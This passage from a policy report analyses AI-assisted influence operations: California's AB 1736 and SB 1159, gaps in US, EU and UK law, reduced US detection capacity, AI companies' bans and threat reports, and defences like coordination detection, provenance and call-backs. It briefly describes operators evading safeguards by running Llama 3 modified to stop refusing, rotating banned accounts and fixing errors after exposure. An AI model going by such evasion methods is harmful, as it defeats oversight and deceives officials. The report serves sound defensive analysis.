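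Five cases can't establish a typical delay, and they probably make exposure look faster than it is, because an operation that began in early 2025 and comes to light in 2028 can't appear in the table yet. Suppose ten operations begin in the same month, and investigators expose five after 9 months and the other five after 36. At 20 months, the average delay among the exposed operations would be 9 months, but the average for all ten would turn out to be 22.5. Even that later average would leave out any operations that nobody ever exposes.

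### California's two laws

California passed two laws on fake public opinion in 2026. Since 1974, the state's Political Reform Act has prohibited lobbyists from creating a "fictitious appearance" of public support or opposition, and from having messages sent to state officials in the name of an invented person, or a real person without their consent. The state later extended the rule to lobbying firms. The first of the 2026 laws, AB 1736, extends it to the companies and groups that employ them, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026).

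LegiScan's *CA AB1736* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 5 February, 12 days before the Los Angeles Times published its findings about the gas appliance emails, so the bill was not a response to them. It probably wouldn't have covered the emails either. The California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026) explains that the act regulates lobbying of the state's legislature and agencies but not of local government, and the air quality agency is a regional district.

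The old rule was rarely enforced. The committee's analysis mentions only one enforcement action in the ban's history, a $2,000 fine in 2012 for a message sent to the legislature on behalf of a nonexistent coalition. A fine of that size would hardly have deterred the broadband industry's 2017 campaign, which cost $4.2 million. Nakano (2026), in *Legislative Update*, reports that the Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the act, expects the cost of the extended rule to be "minor and absorbable", which suggests that it doesn't expect to need many more investigators.

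The law had prohibited invented supporters for half a century before language models made them easy to produce, and it did not need to mention AI to cover them. But there were no investigators who could find violations, and no rule that also applied to whoever paid for them. This partly answers the argument that law is too slow for AI, but it also means another law may change very little.

Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced the second law, SB 1159, the day after the newspaper's report, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September. The law prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI "to falsely represent that a natural person" contacted a government agency, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). It also covers local agencies and applies whether or not the person employs a lobbyist. The section that creates the ban specifies no penalty.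 Both laws should take effect on 1 January 2027, almost 19 months after the vote that made the problem widely known.

AB 1736 and SB 1159 might not apply if someone repeated the Southern California campaign. AB 1736 does not cover regional agencies, and SB 1159 applies only to campaigns that use AI, which CiviClick denies using. To prosecute someone who forged 20,000 letters by copying and pasting, prosecutors would have to use other laws, such as those against giving public agencies false documents. A ban on forging letters by any method would have avoided this gap.

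SB 1159 also states that AI systems are not "persons" with a right to comment or request records. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) observes that no agency had treated AI systems as persons, so the provision's effect is unclear. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy pointed out that Californians may speak at local meetings under an alias, and argued that officials could not reliably tell human comments from automated ones without invading privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could avoid an awkward records request by declaring that an AI had sent it.

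Legislators responded by allowing people to use AI for their own comments and requests, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". That protects a resident who needs help with English, but it may not protect a journalist who uses AI to send the same request to every city in the state. The ban on inventing participants is easier to defend, because it punishes false claims about who is speaking without restricting anonymous speech.

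### A covert approach to an adviser

These laws deal mainly with fake crowds. A separate question is whether any law would apply to a single persona, such as an invented economist whom an operator uses to befriend a legislator's adviser by email.

California has a separate law against undisclosed bots, but it applies only when someone uses a bot to sell something or to influence a vote in an election, so it doesn't cover a bot used to sway an adviser's recommendation. California's laws on election deepfakes have faced free speech challenges, and courts have blocked two of the three that the legislature passed in 2024.

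Federal law has larger gaps. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* reports that the Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write binding rules on AI in campaign material and only clarified that existing prohibitions on misrepresentation apply whatever technology a campaign uses. The commission's authority in this area covers candidates and their agents but not foreign governments or private firms that run personas from abroad. The Justice Department has used sanctions and money laundering laws against foreign bot networks, one case at a time.

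The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign interests to register. A Washington consultant secretly working for a foreign ministry would break the law, but the act would not deter an intelligence officer running a persona from Moscow. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. That might still include cultivating an adviser for a foreign intelligence service, but probably not undisclosed lobbying for a foreign client.

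The European Union regulates more of the technology. Its AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025 and could in principle cover a persona that deceives an adviser. A prosecutor would have to show that the deception materially changed what the adviser did and that significant harm was likely to follow. Investigators have not proved such a change in behaviour in any of the published cases.

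The Act's labelling rules, scheduled to apply from August 2026, are poorly suited to this kind of manipulation. They require people to disclose deepfakes, which would include a cloned voice, but they cover AI-written text only when someone publishes it to inform the public. Developers must also make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, but an operator who wants to deceive an adviser will ignore that requirement or have a person paste the AI's drafts into ordinary emails. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess the risk of manipulation every year and give approved researchers access to data, but it does little about private emails.

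Britain's National Security Act 2023 comes closest to describing this kind of manipulation. It makes foreign interference a crime, including when someone acting on behalf of a foreign power misrepresents their identity or purpose to affect how a person carries out public functions. It also covers true information presented misleadingly, but does not apply to a domestic company acting for itself.

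| Law | Would it cover an invented economist who emails a legislator's adviser? |
|---|---|
| California AB 1736 | Yes, if a company or group that employs lobbyists is responsible and the adviser works for the state |
| California SB 1159 | Probably, if the operator uses AI and contacts the adviser's office; doubtful for a message to a personal account |
| California's bot disclosure law | No |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | Only if someone in the United States acts for a foreign interest |
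| EU ban on manipulative AI | Possibly, but the effect and the harm are hard to prove |
| EU labelling rules | Not for private emails; a cloned voice would need disclosure |
| British foreign interference offence | Yes, if a foreign power is responsible |

None of these laws deals well with indirect manipulation. If the economist convinces the adviser's old friend, and the friend repeats the claim to the adviser in good faith, no official has received a message from a fictitious person. The friend has done nothing wrong, and the operator may never have contacted a public office.

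American legislators who want to close these gaps have to respect the First Amendment's broad protection of anonymous political speech. They also face federal resistance to AI regulation. The Regulatory Review reports that the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, and that two months later the White House recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

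### Public bodies that track foreign influence

A law against secret foreign influence is of little use unless someone looks for that influence. The United States reduced its capacity to detect it in 2025. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its main functions elsewhere.

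Rubio justified the closure by saying that the office had helped to censor Americans. That charge concerns work on public posts, where a government that flags foreign propaganda can easily flag its own citizens' opinions too. It applies much less to warning a senator's aide that a new acquaintance works for a foreign intelligence service. The reorganisation reduced both kinds of work because the same units often did both.

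Intelligence agencies still have some capacity to track foreign activity. Before the 2026 midterms, two Democrats in Congress described a classified report the agencies had produced on Russian activity. But Congress has limited information of its own about fake accounts. In October 2025, some members wrote to social media companies to ask how common bots were on their platforms and how the companies worked with federal agencies.

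European governments have kept or built more. France has a dedicated agency, VIGINUM, which published a technical report on CopyCop in May 2025, four months before Recorded Future described the network's latest expansion. The findings of VIGINUM and the EU's diplomatic service broadly agree with Recorded Future's, which makes the attribution to Russia more credible than if it came from a single company.

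The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) coordinates fact-checkers across Europe. More than 40 organisations contributed to its report *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), which covered September. The most widespread false stories that month included AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet. The report appeared on 20 October, a delay of three weeks, which is short compared with those in the first table, and individual fact-checks appear sooner. However, the network finds stories because many people share them, so it would not notice a false report that only one adviser received.

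Britain has tried a more direct method, which is to warn the people whom foreign agents approach. In November 2025 its domestic security service, MI5, alerted members of parliament and their staff to LinkedIn profiles that it believed Chinese intelligence was using to contact people in Westminster. Although MI5 did not attribute the approaches to AI, the alert is the best model for this problem because it reached advisers directly and didn't depend on a prosecution. However, MI5 had to discover the profiles before it could warn anyone.

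### Account bans and threat reports

AI companies can sometimes see an operation before it begins, because operators ask their models to plan campaigns and write messages. Anthropic says that this often lets it disrupt a campaign early, but that it cannot see what happens once the material leaves its systems. EDMO's fact-checkers, by contrast, see only what people have published.

An operation can continue after one of its accounts is banned. The Bangladeshi operator described earlier rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects the people behind that campaign to try again and has built software to recognise their habits. No published evidence shows how much an operation's output falls after a ban, or how quickly operators find another model.

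Exposure has limits too. The Burke Institute's website was still publishing after OpenAI's report, according to Brandt. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that the institute had also corrected one of the errors OpenAI had pointed out, replacing the Australian food scientist's name on the migration article with that of one of the real authors. An aide who checked the article a week later would have found less wrong with it. Publishing detailed evidence helps others recognise an operation, but it also shows the operators which mistakes to fix.

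Companies can get faster results by sharing information. Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after OpenAI shared its findings. Anthropic first learned about the radio operation in the Central African Republic from outside investigators who specialise in the Wagner Group, and Anthropic and the investigators each had evidence that the other could not have collected.

Brandt argues that regular public reports would let more people do this, since journalists, academics and other companies could follow up the leads. The companies report often but not on a fixed schedule. OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) in February, its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) in June, and separate reports in August and October. Anthropic published three reports in 2025 and then none of comparable scope until September 2026. An operation that Anthropic stopped in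 December 2025 could therefore have stayed out of public view for nine months.

The June report covers accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators mainly tried to influence Americans. They had uploaded a document to ChatGPT describing their strategy, including how to set up social media accounts that platforms would not detect. AI companies catch operators who upload such documents, but will presumably catch fewer as operators learn not to upload them.

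### Persuasion in the companies' safety policies

Leading AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model and how they will respond if they find any. They have disagreed about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI removed it as a tracked category in April 2025 and said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a category for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the expected result.

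OpenAI's approach has some merit. A test before release would measure a model's persuasive ability in a laboratory, but the weak results of the secretly persuasive chatbot suggest that the danger depends mostly on access and on how an operator uses the model. A ban on covert lobbying addresses that use directly.

Investigations have the disadvantage of starting only after someone has the model. By testing a new model before release, a company could at least learn that it is much better at, say, maintaining a false identity for months, and have time to prepare. Even DeepMind's category might not help a single minister's adviser, because its threshold refers to severe harm, and a deception that changes one clause in a pension bill may fall well short of that.

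Neither policy applies to a model that an operator has downloaded. Recorded Future found evidence that CopyCop generates articles with two versions of Meta's Llama 3, a freely available model, modified so that they no longer refuse requests. The network runs them on its own computers, so no company sees the instructions or has an account to ban. Russia's military intelligence service reportedly helped to pay for this setup. The models were small and already dated in 2025, and much stronger ones are now free to download.

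Recorded Future identified CopyCop's sites through shared servers and batches of domain names registered together, and has documented the network repeatedly since May 2024. The operators still set up more than 300 sites in 2025. An operator who used the same models only to write private emails would need no websites and would leave far fewer traces of this kind.

### Technical defences

Investigators exposed these networks by looking for coordination, or signs that supposedly independent accounts have a common controller. The French sites published within three minutes of each other and ran on shared infrastructure. The Chinese sites followed the state broadcaster's schedule to the minute. This evidence is more useful than trying to recognise AI-written text. The Regulatory Review cites a study in which AI-generated election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more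 than half of cases. Plenty of honest people also use AI to write, so recognising AI-written text would not show that it is disinformation.

Coordination is easiest to find in large, careless campaigns. An operator can hide it by varying the timing and keeping personas on separate servers, and a single persona involves no coordination. Real people also coordinate, and software may flag union members who all write to a legislator on the same morning. A platform that removes accounts automatically could silence them. Signs of common control justify an investigation, but a platform or agency should confirm that the senders are fake before it discards what they wrote.

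Content provenance instead attaches a record of where a file came from. California is introducing it in stages. Large AI developers had to begin marking AI-made images, audio and video in mid-2026. Large platforms must show users the provenance information from early 2027, and makers of cameras and similar devices must offer a way to mark genuine recordings from early 2028. A regulator who received a recording marked as genuine, in which a manager admitted that a safety test was falsified, could then more confidently reject a claim that it was AI-generated. The benefit depends on how many devices and platforms use the system, and the absence of a mark would not show whether a recording was genuine or fabricated.

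Provenance does little against the other deceptions. California's rules do not cover text, so the verification tools that SB 1159 lets agencies use cannot detect whether a chatbot wrote an email. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out provenance marks. Genuine photographs with false explanations, like those from the schools in Peru, would pass every check. A permanent record of who made a recording could also expose a whistleblower, so a good system has to verify the device or the editing history without requiring the person's name.

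For officials, the simplest defence is to call the supposed sender back on a number the office already has. The California privacy committee's analysis describes how a multinational company lost $25.6 million in Hong Kong after an employee joined a video call in which all the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fake. The familiar faces gave the employee false confidence, but a separate call to any one of those colleagues would probably have exposed the fraud.

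That is a single case, and nobody appears to have measured how many impostors call-backs stop in public offices. Call-backs should work well against impostors like those who posed as Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio, whose real offices are easy to reach. The call has to go through a different channel from the original message, because someone who has taken over a friend's WhatsApp account can also answer messages there. Call-backs work badly with strangers, as Southern California's air quality agency found when hardly anyone it contacted replied. They also fail if the caller really is an old friend who believes a false story, in which case an adviser has to ask where the friend heard it.

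Call-backs raise almost no free speech problem, since they help an office decide what to believe without stopping anyone from speaking. They also take little time if staff reserve them for messages that matter, such as a request for a confidential list, a change of position or a new fact that arrives just before a vote.

Schroeder and colleagues want to combine such scattered evidence in an AI Influence Observatory, where researchers, civil society groups and international organisations would share what they know about operations and respond together. Some of this sharing already happens. EDMO pools fact-checks, OpenAI and Meta exchange leads, and France's agency built on Graphika's discovery of the Chinese sites. These cases suggest that pooling evidence helps, but they don't show how much time it saves.

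An observatory would have to earn the trust of people who suspect it of policing opinion. It could publish its evidence, let the accused respond, and investigate only who controls an account, not whether the account's claims are true. Its greatest weakness in protecting officials is that it could not see private messages. Monitoring them would be a serious intrusion, so the observatory would depend on advisers to report approaches voluntarily. An adviser who has been fooled may be too embarrassed to do so unless the office treats reports as useful information rather than admissions of fault.
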